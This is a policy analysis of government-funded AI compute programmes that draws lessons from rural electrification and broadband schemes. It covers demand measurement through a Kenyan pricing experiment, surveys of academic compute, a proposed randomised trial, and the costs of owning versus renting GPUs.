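# Building public AI compute: lessons from national broadband and rural electrification programmes

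## What public AI compute is and which programmes it is compared with

Public AI compute is computing power that a government pays for, wholly or partly, so that chosen groups outside the large technology companies can use it to build or study artificial intelligence. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and India all have programmes of this kind, and most of them serve university researchers first. Advocates often compare them with the programmes that brought electricity, and later broadband, to places where private companies would not build. Those programmes also had to estimate costs, choose builders, write access rules and get people to use the result, and they have long records, which public compute lacks. How much of that record applies to public compute depends on how similar computer chips are to power lines, and in some respects they are quite different.

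### Compute, GPUs and GPU-hours

"Compute" means the processing power that trains and runs AI models, along with the hardware and software that provide it. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. A large data centre holds thousands of GPUs, with the cabling and cooling they need.

Training creates a model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through a program that gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In inference, someone sends the finished model a question and chips compute an answer. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, followed by inference that needs GPUs for as long as anyone uses the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters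 anyone can download, run and examine, but running a large one still requires chips that somebody has to supply.

Programmes typically grant access in GPU-hours, each of which is one GPU used for one hour. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, offers newcomers and people testing their code up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to use within three months, in its current call for applications, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. That is enough to run four or five chips continuously for three months, or 100 chips for about four days. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at an estimated 100,000 chips by December 2025. That many chips running together use 10,000 GPU-hours in six minutes. The Abilene chips are also newer than the British ones and do more work per hour, so GPU-hours on different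 machines are not exactly comparable.

### Why universities and non-profits cannot buy what companies buy

Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, attribute the high price of chips to high demand and a specialised international supply chain, in which Nvidia designs many of the leading chips, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation makes them, and firms such as Microsoft and Amazon own or control the data centres. The companies face high prices too, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American ones to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of US output.

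They can do this because the chips earn money. In the same authors' financial model, a 100-megawatt data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. They describe a site of that size as too small for training frontier models, the most capable of the day. A company can borrow against that revenue, but a university that publishes its results has no comparable revenue to borrow against.

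Nagar and Eaves explain the gap with the concept of a public good, which nobody can be prevented from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Scientific knowledge is the standard example. Its producers collect little of its value, so they depend on outside money, usually from a government, and AI research now also requires expensive computing power. The argument is strong for universities and non-profits but weaker for small firms, which hope to sell what they produce. Nagar and Eaves acknowledge that American start-ups may find private finance, but start-ups in countries with few investors have a better claim to public support.

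Outsiders can also send questions to a company's model over the internet, sometimes with free credits. This is enough for some research, but usually not for research that requires examining a model's internals or retraining it. Tan and colleagues add that the company may monitor this use or withdraw access, and that researchers often cannot tell which version of the model they are testing.

### The public compute programmes

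Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, define public compute as any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources. Campaigners often set further conditions. The Mozilla Foundation asks for a focus on uses that the market neglects, and the British think tank Common Wealth asks for public ownership. Davies and Vipra's definition covers both vouchers for commercial cloud services and state-owned supercomputers, and the programmes below include both.

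The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. It pools time on government supercomputers with cloud credits and other donations from companies, and NSF counts more than 25 private partners. Nagar and Eaves calculated in August 2025 that the pool equalled roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which they thought was probably too little for the country's researchers. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF has now awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego to provide a portal, training and coordination. The partners still supply the computing.

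Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on dedicated machines. According to the official guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, its purpose is to correct an "acute under-provision" of public compute for AI research. The £250 million first stage funded two supercomputers: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports 414 projects from 43 universities in an evaluation of that stage. The government plans to increase AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

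EuroHPC is a joint undertaking through which European countries share supercomputers, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its AI Factories, which date from late 2024, combine supercomputers with support for researchers, start-ups and industry. The largest will have up to 25,000 AI processors, enough only for "middle-range" models, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The planned Gigafactories are much bigger sites that consortia would build with public and private money. The EU opened a call for seven of them in July 2026. The hoped-for funding is over €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, but Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn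 bid*, puts the amount actually committed at about €1 billion. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) explains that the new rules allow the EU to own a share of a site's computing time and pass it on to start-ups. This is close to an advance purchase, in which a government commits to buying part of a facility's output and so helps the builder raise private money.

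The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian government approved in March 2024, relies mainly on private suppliers. It runs a marketplace where researchers, students and entrepreneurs can find computing time, and it issues vouchers that cover part of the price.

California and New York have their own schemes. CalCompute is a planned public cluster for researchers and start-ups in California. The state law behind it, SB 53 of 2025, sets up a body to design it and leaves almost everything else undecided. Empire AI is a consortium of New York's leading universities that share high-performance computers for what the state calls responsible AI research.

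### The electricity and broadband programmes

The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) is the programme people cite most. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1935, when American cities had electricity but most farms did not, and Congress made it permanent the next year. The REA lent money, chiefly to farmer-owned cooperatives, which it also helped to organise. Ali counts 927 rural electric cooperatives with 2.5 million customers by 1956 in *The Legacy of the Rural Electrification Act*. The share of rural America with electricity rose from 33 per cent in 1940 to 96 per cent in 1956.

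Kenya and India took up the same task much later. Kenya's Last Mile Connectivity Project began in 2015 with loans from development banks and offered cheap connections to households near existing transformers. India first targeted villages with a 2005 national scheme, and counted a village as electrified once a tenth of its homes had a connection. In 2017 it began a second scheme, Saubhagya, to connect the remaining households.

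Among the broadband programmes, Australia's National Broadband Network (NBN) is the most centralised. The government founded a state-owned company in 2009 to build a national network and sell capacity to retailers. The original plan was to run fibre to 93 per cent of premises. After 2013, a new government switched much of the network to a mix of cheaper technologies, including the old copper lines.

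From 2011, New Zealand's Ultra-Fast Broadband programme invested public money in fibre networks alongside private and locally owned companies. The companies had to sell access to retailers on equal terms and could not sell to households themselves. By the end of 2022, the fibre had reached areas with about 87 per cent of the population.

BEAD, the US Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, dates from 2021 and has a budget of $42.45 billion. The federal government divides the money among the states, and each state picks providers to serve places without fast internet.

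### Why people compare them, and four differences

Rural electrification, broadband and public AI compute all require heavy spending before the first user can be served. A power company must build the line whether two farms connect or twenty, so in sparsely populated areas it often expects a loss and doesn't build. Most of the cost of a computing cluster also comes up front, and the market also leaves out people whom society may want to serve.

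However, the reasons for leaving out farmers and academic users of compute differ. Power companies had claimed that farmers would not buy electricity at any price, but the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power project of the 1930s, showed that they would buy it at a reasonable one. Loans were therefore enough to get many lines built, because customers' bills could repay them. Most academic users will never pay bills that cover the cost of a cluster, so a government that provides compute for them is funding research and should expect to keep paying.

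| | Power lines and fibre | AI compute | What changes for a public programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | Decades | A few years | The government has to fund replacements as well as construction |
| Sharing | Many homes use one network at the same time | A GPU-hour that one project uses is lost to the rest | Somebody has to ration |
| Who gets service | Everyone in an area, at least as the aim | Projects that reviewers select | The share of people with access is a poor measure of success |
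| Distance | The line has to reach the building | Users connect over the internet | The machines can stand wherever land and power are cheap |

A public AI machine's working life can be short. Dawn was not yet fully operational in July 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and in October 2026 UKRI replaced it with its successor, Zenith, on the list of machines open to applicants. The buildings and grid connections last much longer than the chips, and that part of a programme does resemble an electricity network.

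The row on sharing needs a qualification, because electricity is also used up. A kilowatt-hour that one farm uses is unavailable to its neighbour, but farms pay for electricity, so it is rationed by price. EuroHPC and AIRR charge researchers nothing, so reviewers have to decide which projects get compute, and a good project can be turned down. A network operator seldom has to choose between households in this way.

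Distance is a smaller problem for public compute than it was for rural electrification. Isambard-AI and Dawn stood in two cities and served 43 universities without a new line to any of them. China has gone furthest in serving users from a distance. Under its East Data, West Computing programme, data centres in western provinces such as Gansu and Inner Mongolia use the cheaper clean energy there and serve the rest of the country. Long lines to remote customers took up most of a rural electrification budget, but compute has almost no equivalent cost. Remote users may still lack the skills or staff to use the machine, which a faster connection would not provide.

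### The dispute over the utility analogy

Tan and colleagues group public AI with "highways, libraries, water, or electricity". According to Nagar and Eaves, China's planners treat computing power in much the same way and are building a national network from which researchers can buy it. A similar argument was made earlier for broadband, which President Joe Biden's announcement called "the new electricity" when he proposed a large infrastructure plan in March 2021.

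Ali, a telecommunications scholar, accepts the likeness up to a point. Companies neglected rural customers in both cases, for lack of a return, and in both cases communities responded by building for themselves. His complaint is that politicians remember the REA as a bank and forget whom it lent to. The private power companies had wanted the whole first budget. The REA favoured the cooperatives, and promoted electricity with a travelling show as well as loans. Broadband policy, on his account, departed from this in three ways:

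- The largest companies got the most money. From 2015 the federal regulator gave ten of them about $1.5 billion a year, with light duties to build and speed targets that were already out of date, and some still failed to deliver.
- The government stopped backing local provision. Eighteen states banned or hindered municipal broadband.
- Cooperatives lost their place. Until 2018 the regulator's funds excluded electric cooperatives altogether.

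The differences Ali identifies all concern who receives public money and on what terms, rather than the wires themselves, and that question applies directly to compute. His evidence is limited because he advocates for local networks, and because the years in which rural electrification tripled were also years of war and then of rising farm incomes. The figures show that cooperatives could electrify rural areas, but they don't rule out that others could have done so under the same loan terms.

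*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, calls for publicly owned computing and utility-style regulation of private AI companies, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. Responding to the paper, Lockwood, an engineer who has worked in government supercomputing, rejects the analogy with utilities because geography ties a utility to its customers, while AI companies compete worldwide. A power company in Ohio cannot move its lines abroad when the state caps its prices, but an AI company that dislikes its regulator can build its next data centre in another country.

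Phillips-Robins and colleagues provide some support for this. They modelled the returns on the same data centre in ten countries and found that a one-year delay drops the United States from the top group to fifth place. So locations do compete, although the researchers call their conclusions tentative.

The objection seems much stronger against regulation than against access programmes, because no company has a reason to leave the country when a university receives GPU-hours. Lockwood in fact cites the supercomputers of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation as proof that a government can provide computing through contractors, without owning every stage of production.

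Global competition does affect access programmes in another way. A farm that got a power line in 1940 had the same electricity as the city, and kept it, whereas a research computer's standing depends on what everyone else buys. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI ranked eleventh among the world's supercomputers in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later. Partly for this reason, Lockwood calls it "not tractable" for a government to train rivals to the leading models for safety researchers to inspect, and he prefers partnerships with the companies. His argument is about training frontier models, but much safety research involves experiments on existing models, and an allocation of ordinary size is enough for many of those.

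## Measuring who lacks compute and what they would use

A government that plans to pay for compute can first try to find out who lacks it and how much they would use. In May 2015 Kenya announced that its electrification programme, the Last Mile Connectivity Project, would charge rural households $171 for a connection. It based the price on the energy ministry's prediction of how many would pay. The year before, three economists had offered several hundred households a connection at that price, and far fewer had accepted than the ministry predicted.

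### The Kenyan price experiment

For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2019), Lee, Miguel and Wolfram worked with Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority in 150 communities in the west of the country. Each community had a transformer, but in a census of households within 600 metres of one, 94.5 per cent had no connection. The standard price of a connection was $398, while most rural households had an annual income of less than $1,000 per person.

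The economists sampled 2,289 unconnected households, about 15 in each community. They left 75 communities at the standard price and randomly assigned each of the other 75 one of three lower prices. Households in those communities received a letter from the authority and had eight weeks to accept and pay. The offer included basic wiring, with one light socket and two power outlets.

| Price of a connection | Households in the group | Share that connected |
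|---|---|---|
| $398 (standard price) | 1,150 | 1.3% |
| $284 | 380 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 379 | 23.7% |
| $0 | 380 | about 96% |

These points trace a demand curve, which shows the share of households that would connect at each price and roughly what a connection is worth to them. About 17 per cent of households would connect at $171 but not at $284, so they presumably value a connection somewhere between the two prices. The sum of these values across all households is the area under the curve, which Lee and colleagues use to measure consumer surplus. It came to $12,421 for an average community of about 85 unconnected households, or $147 per household.

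Because the prices varied, so did the number of houses that contractors had to connect in each place, and the experiment could therefore measure costs too. The average cost falls as more houses share a community's main line of poles. Where M households connect, the estimated average cost in dollars is

2,453 / M + 999 − 3.2 M

The $2,453 is the fixed cost of the local line, and the last term allows for each further connection being slightly cheaper. One household alone would cost about $3,450, and twenty would cost about $1,060 each. With every household connected, the average comes down to $739. (The last term is imprecise, but if the true saving is smaller, full coverage costs more.)

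Connecting a whole community costs $62,618, about five times what the connections are worth to residents. The demand curve lies below the cost of the next connection at every level of coverage, so any subsidy would fund connections that cost more than they are worth. The weakest part of the estimate is the value to the 1.3 per cent who paid the full price, because they might have paid much more. Even if the keenest of them would have paid $3,000, the cost would still exceed the value by $39,422.

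A separate calculation based on electricity use gave a similar answer. Newly connected households used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, which implies that a connection was worth between $98 and $293 to them. At Nairobi's average of 190 kilowatt-hours a month, it would be worth at least $1,857. Most of the value of a connection evidently depends on the appliances people can afford. Surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection found no meaningful effect on assets, health or children's test scores.

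### Why demand was low and costs were high

The households may have wanted electricity but lacked the cash. In a survey before the offers, Lee and colleagues asked whether people would take a connection at various hypothetical prices. At $171, 57.6 per cent said yes. When the question added that they would have to pay within six weeks, only 27.2 per cent said yes, close to the 23.7 per cent who accepted the real offer. Credit limits seem to explain a good part of the low take-up. But even the more generous answers imply that a connection was worth about $447 per household, less than the $739 it cost.

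The service was also poor. Households waited an average of 188 days for power after submitting their paperwork, and 29 of the 150 transformers had long outages, typically lasting months. Contractors' invoices came within 2 per cent of the budget, but enumerators counted 21 per cent fewer poles than the plans called for. Some of the missing poles may have been padding in the designs, and some of the money was probably diverted.

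The economists then estimated that mass electrification would gain $83 per household if there were no credit limits, breakdowns, delays or leakage, and if incomes rose for 30 years. Their negative result therefore applies to connections as Kenya supplied them to households this poor, not to electricity in general.

Two lessons carry over to compute. Nearly everyone accepts a free connection, including people who will hardly use it, so a long list of applicants for free GPU-hours is weak evidence of need. Only charging different people different prices revealed the fivefold gap between what a connection cost and what it was worth to a household.

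The consumer surplus test works poorly for research compute. A household keeps most of the benefit of its own electricity, but published research is a public good, so the amount a university group would pay for GPU-hours leaves out most of the research's value. A programme could therefore fail the Kenyan test and still be worth its cost. Willingness to pay is more useful for comparing compute with other ways the group could spend the money.

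### How American broadband maps identify unserved places

Broadband agencies in the United States instead look for need by mapping where service already exists. GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the method. Internet providers report which locations they can serve to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. The FCC publishes the results on a national map, which other agencies use to decide where money may go. Under BEAD, the $42 billion programme, a location generally qualifies if no provider offers it 100 megabits per second for downloads and 20 for uploads.

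The providers that supply the data have an interest in what they report, because reporting a village as served makes it harder for a rival to get a grant to build there. The FCC therefore lets the public challenge the map. A challenger can argue that reported service is not available or that the map omits a building, and local governments, tribes and providers can file such challenges in bulk.

Small communities find bulk challenges difficult. GAO interviewed 12 programme participants and eight other organisations, and three in each group described the challenges as too burdensome. One participant had geographic data on coverage but gave up because it would have had to submit separate information for every location. Another said that an organisation with few staff could not gather the evidence. The FCC replied that it accepts some evidence that covers many locations at once, such as photographs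 of uninstalled network equipment. It has also offered training and twice asked for public comments on the process, although one participant said that small providers may never see the notices.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. But most interviewees were organisations that had taken part in a federal programme or represented others, and a small town that had never applied for anything would probably find the process even harder. Errors are likely to last longest in places without the staff to contest them, which are often the places the money is meant to help. GAO recommended that the FCC seek out and help smaller communities and providers, and the FCC agreed.

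The map can also count promised service as actual service. An FCC auction in 2020 awarded subsidies to cover about 5.2 million locations, and providers have since defaulted on some 2 million of them. Until a provider defaulted, other programmes generally treated its locations as already served. Eight of the auction's winners announced defaults after BEAD fixed its list of eligible locations on 6 June 2025, which left their areas with neither the original project nor a claim on BEAD.

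Compute has no equivalent map, and one based on universities' own reports would have the opposite bias, because a university that wants a share of a new machine benefits from reporting few GPUs. The map would also need a standard of adequate service, comparable to the 100 megabits used for broadband. Counting chips is not enough, because a department may own plenty but have a two-week queue for them. A workable standard might be that a group can get eight connected GPUs for two weeks, or about 2,700 GPU-hours, at a few days' notice. A planned cluster should not count towards this standard until researchers can log in.

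### The evidence on academic compute

The best-known survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), covered only 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks at better-equipped institutions. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. For 41 per cent, the local cluster could not combine several machines on one job, which rules out training larger models however many chips the university owns. One professor at a liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national pool of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

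The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people with a grievance about GPUs may have been more likely to answer. The survey is also more than two years old. It is probably reliable for the rough size of an academic group's resources, but much less reliable for the exact share of academics who are dissatisfied.

The second half of the paper deserves more attention from programme planners. In it, Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it takes to train well-known models on academic hardware. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days on four A100s (an older Nvidia chip) with default settings, and 18 days with the best combination of standard efficiency techniques. Across the Pythia family, the average speed-up was more than fourfold in the cases where the default settings worked at all. For a group that doesn't know these techniques,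 a good engineer could help as much as quadrupling its hardware.

In Germany, 55 of 64 universities have a high-performance computing cluster, compared with eight of 38 universities of applied sciences, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Ten of the 87 clusters counted are open only to particular research groups. In the United States, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of users of the national shared computers from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

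That concentration is hard to interpret because research-intensive universities employ more researchers and would dominate even if access were fair. Allen and Taufer suspect that the application process also contributes. Applying for grants and machine time requires staff and time free from teaching, so it is harder for universities with the least of both. They also found that median spending on computing research is $6.1 million at research-intensive universities in states that have historically won little federal research money, compared with $14.9 million at similar universities elsewhere. The two professors are arguing for the question to be studied, and they acknowledge that there is little systematic data on regional and mainly undergraduate institutions. These are the institutions most likely to lack compute, and the broadband map was likewise least informative about the places most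 likely to lack service.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the average was 46. Papers from institutions with more total computing power tended to get more citations, while the number of GPUs alone mattered less. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers had used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

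Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They measured each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest reported set-up by the chips' peak speed. For 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by computing power had 84 to 90 per cent of the total but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. After adjustment for year, venue, topic and team size, ten times the computing power was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher. Adding computing power to the statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation between papers.

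A tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of three or four percentile points, but that doesn't settle whether public compute is worth funding. The comparison covers only published papers that reported their hardware, so it leaves out projects dropped for lack of GPUs, much as electricity bills leave out people without a connection. Researchers also choose questions to suit their machines, and a clever paper that used four GPUs may owe some of its ingenuity to that limit. Chen and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as causal. The results do undermine the idea that a government can raise the quality of research simply by giving bigger allocations to groups that already have machines.

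Published figures also understate how much compute research uses. Only 16.5 per cent of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection stated how many GPUs they used. The team also surveyed authors, and could compare the published number with the author's own for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 per cent of cases, often for unpublished experiments, and fewer in 15 per cent. A planner who adds up the GPUs in published papers will therefore buy too few to support the same amount of research.

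### A trial to find out what researchers would use

Economists distinguish stated demand, which is what people say they would buy, from revealed demand, which is what they choose when they have to give something up. Nearly all the evidence that researchers want more compute is of stated demand. The two-thirds who were unhappy with their clusters gave up nothing by saying so. Applications for free compute time are slightly better evidence because they take effort to write, but that effort deters small colleges more than large laboratories, so applications reflect administrative capacity as much as need.

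A government could run the Kenyan experiment on research groups for a modest sum. Lee and colleagues could not fully separate households that did not want electricity from those that could not pay for it, and a trial that charged academics for compute would have the same problem, since most have no budget for it. To avoid this, the government would need to give every group in the trial the same research money and let it choose between GPU-hours and other uses, such as a student's salary or a dataset.

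The trial might draw 80 university departments at random from a full list that includes those that have never applied for anything, and take three research groups from each. Every group would get €10,000 for research and the right to buy up to 5,000 GPU-hours. Each department would be randomly assigned one of four prices per GPU-hour: zero, €0.50, €1 or €2. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a language model trained from scratch, uses the top price to cost its A100 chips. A group that buys all its hours would spend the whole €10,000 at that price and none of it at a price of zero. All groups in a department should face the same price, because colleagues would otherwise pass cheap hours to one another.

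Half the departments at each price would receive only an account and the documentation. The other half would also get several days with an engineer who adapts their code to the machine. Comparing the two halves would test whether the shortage is partly a lack of skill. Before the offer, every group would answer a survey question about how many hours it would buy at its price. If the answers are close to the real purchases, as the Kenyan answers were once the question included a deadline, later programmes can rely on surveys, which cost far less.

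The offer should stay open for an academic year. Eight weeks was a short time for a farmer who had to raise $171, and it would be just as short for a lecturer whose teaching ends in June. The organisers should record both the hours groups buy and the hours they use, and ask groups that buy none why.

With these numbers, and assuming that groups in the same department behave only slightly alike, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in take-up between groups with and without an engineer. It would easily detect a drop like the Kenyan one, from 96 per cent to 24, but a five-point effect would be too small to detect. The trial would need at most 1.2 million GPU-hours and €2.4 million in research money, and payments would recover some of that money.

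The results would help decide what to buy. If most groups take the hours when they are free but keep the cash when the price is €2, something other than GPUs is holding them back, and ordinary research grants would probably help them more. If many still buy at €2, the shortage is real. If the engineer raises use as much as a price cut does, the programme should hire engineers before it orders more chips. The results would not measure the research's value to other people, which governments would still have to judge.

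### What the largest British grant can do

The trial's 1.2 million GPU-hours are fewer than a single project could receive in Britain. The *AI open access call*, now closed, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, for use over six or 12 months. The maximum would keep about 160 GPUs, or 3 per cent of the machine, running continuously for a year.

To compare this with other projects, it helps to convert it into arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a training run. A chip of this class can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, and 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable target. The total is then

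1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

Many academic groups would get less. *EngGPT2* reports a measured average utilisation of 21 per cent for its own training, with peaks of 31 per cent. At 21 per cent, the grant yields only about 10²⁴ floating-point operations.

The leading companies' training runs are much larger. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 250 of these grants. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, or 50 grants. A reply in the same thread notes that this statement does not rule out that the company's biggest models used more.

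Only outside guesses exist for those. One, in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI*, uses the electricity that an AI company could devote to training in late 2025 to estimate about 200,000 H100 chips. Running that many chips for three months at 40 per cent efficiency gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, assuming the training uses a lower precision at which the chips run twice as fast. Whatever the precision, the run takes about 440 million GPU-hours, more than 300 times the largest British grant. Isambard-AI would need about nine years to complete it with no other users.

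So no allocation of this kind will reproduce a frontier model. It will pay for a great deal else.

| Project | GPU-hours on chips of this class | How many fit in 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch (Khandelwal and colleagues) | about 770 | about 1,800 |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch (Khandelwal and colleagues) | about 6,100 | about 230 |
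| Training the model in *EngGPT2* | about 78,000 | about 18 |
| Frontier training run, outside estimate | about 440 million | about 1/300 |

The figures for the two small models assume well-tuned code. A group using default settings might complete only a quarter as many runs. The *EngGPT2* run cost about €500,000 and took 250,000 GPU-hours on slower chips, which the table converts to hours on faster chips, assuming the same efficiency.

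Grants could also support further training of a large existing model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project that used about 4.6 × 10²³ operations to do this. It took 88,000 GPU-hours on B200 chips, which are newer and faster than Isambard-AI's. The same work would take about 320,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI at 40 per cent efficiency, so the largest grant could cover four such projects. The true requirement may be lower, because the efficiency figure comes from a smaller model.

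The most valuable use of a large grant may be to repeat training runs with small changes. With 230 runs, a group can change one ingredient at a time, such as the data or the training method, and measure the effect. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what happens when nobody can afford this. Researchers credited the success of CLIP, an influential 2021 image model, mainly to its training objective, and controlled experiments did not show that this credit was excessive until more than two years later.

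Much academic work needs far less compute. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the academics in the 2024 survey used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones, and 57 per cent used them to analyse how models work. The 10,000 GPU-hours that UKRI offers newcomers would be enough to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model once in full, with a third of the time left to study it. A programme can therefore reach many researchers with small grants and reserve large ones for experiments that need hundreds of runs or a very large model.

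A research group can study behaviour that appears only in the newest and largest models if a company releases the model's parameters or gives outsiders access, but it cannot train a comparable model to see where the behaviour came from. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a compute grant equal to 1/250 of the largest known training run will equal about 1/1,250 of the largest run a year later.

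## Choosing whether to own machines, buy time or subsidise users

Once a government has a rough idea of how many GPU-hours researchers need, it can meet that need in several ways. It can leave researchers to rent chips on the market with their ordinary grants, or it can buy and run machines itself, as Britain did with Isambard-AI. It can lend to bodies that the users own, as the REA lent to farmers' cooperatives. It can also buy time in advance from private builders, as planned for the European Gigafactories, or give researchers credits to spend with cloud companies, as the American pilot partly does. Broadband programmes differed in similar ways. Australia used a state-owned company, New Zealand invested jointly with private firms, and BEAD funded providers through grants.

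The choice mostly decides who loses money when chips stand idle or when rental prices fall.

| Option | Who owns the machines | Who pays for idle chips | Who loses when rental prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the market | Companies | The companies | The companies |
| Own and operate | The government or a university | The government | The government, which could have rented for less |
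| Lend to users | The users' cooperative | Its members, and the lender if they default | The members, and the lender if they default |
| Buy time in advance | A private builder | The government for its share, the builder for the rest | The government for its share, the builder for the rest |
| Give credits | Cloud companies | The cloud companies | The cloud companies, while the same credits buy more hours |

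### Leaving provision to the market

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments should not spend public money on an industry this lucrative, because a data centre that can get power will earn enough without a subsidy, and cheap electricity won't help one that can't. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $540 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million and removing the usual state tax breaks costs $338 million. They therefore want governments to speed up permits and grid connections, and they expect the European Gigafactories to steer capital towards sites that open much later than commercial ones. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest from possible builders, and in the same month OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first chips. A large cluster was running there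 by December, seven months before the European tender opened.

This is a good argument about where companies build data centres, but it has little bearing on who can afford to use them. Faster permits don't help a research group with no cloud budget. To serve such groups through the market, a government would have to include money for renting compute in research grants and trust that chips would be available.

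In early 2026, AI chips were often unavailable to rent. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists on-demand H100 chips as sold out in February, March and April. Contract prices for the same chip rose from $1.45–$2.00 an hour in December 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April. A university grant budgeted at December's prices would have bought over a quarter fewer hours by then.

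The shortage has since eased. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November 2026. A doctoral student with a three-year grant can't wait out such price swings or pass them on to customers, as a company can.

### When owning costs less than renting

An owner pays for a chip whether or not anyone uses it, while a renter pays only for the hours used. Owning is therefore cheaper once the chip is busy enough, and the threshold is

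break-even utilisation = (purchase cost ÷ years of life + yearly running cost) ÷ (8,760 × rental price per hour)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

In late 2025 the stockbroker Bernstein estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips costs $5.9 million, including $2.5 million for the building, power and other physical infrastructure (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025). That is about $82,000 per chip. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $5.7 million for a rack of the newer GB300, plus $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run it. Reasonable round figures are $80,000 per chip upfront and $4,500 per chip a year in running costs.

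The running cost is the less reliable of the two figures, because IntuitionLabs took it from another source. A very large company pays less, and a university consortium is unlikely to match it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the same ratio, an $80,000 chip would cost about $1,900 a year to run.

Rental prices vary much more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. In November 2026 the median for the B300, the chip in GB300 racks, was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 for customers who reserved in advance. The index leaves out the lower prices that large buyers negotiate. SemiAnalysis, whose index favours prices that move with the market over fixed list prices, gives $3.68 an hour for the slightly older B200 in April.

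At the reserved price and with a five-year life, the break-even is

(80,000 ÷ 5 + 4,500) ÷ (8,760 × 5.02) = 20,500 ÷ 43,975 ≈ 47%

| Life of the chip | Renting at $9.32 | Renting at $5.02 | Renting at $3.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 47% | 64% |
| 4 years | 30% | 56% | 76% |
| 3 years | 38% | 71% | 97% |

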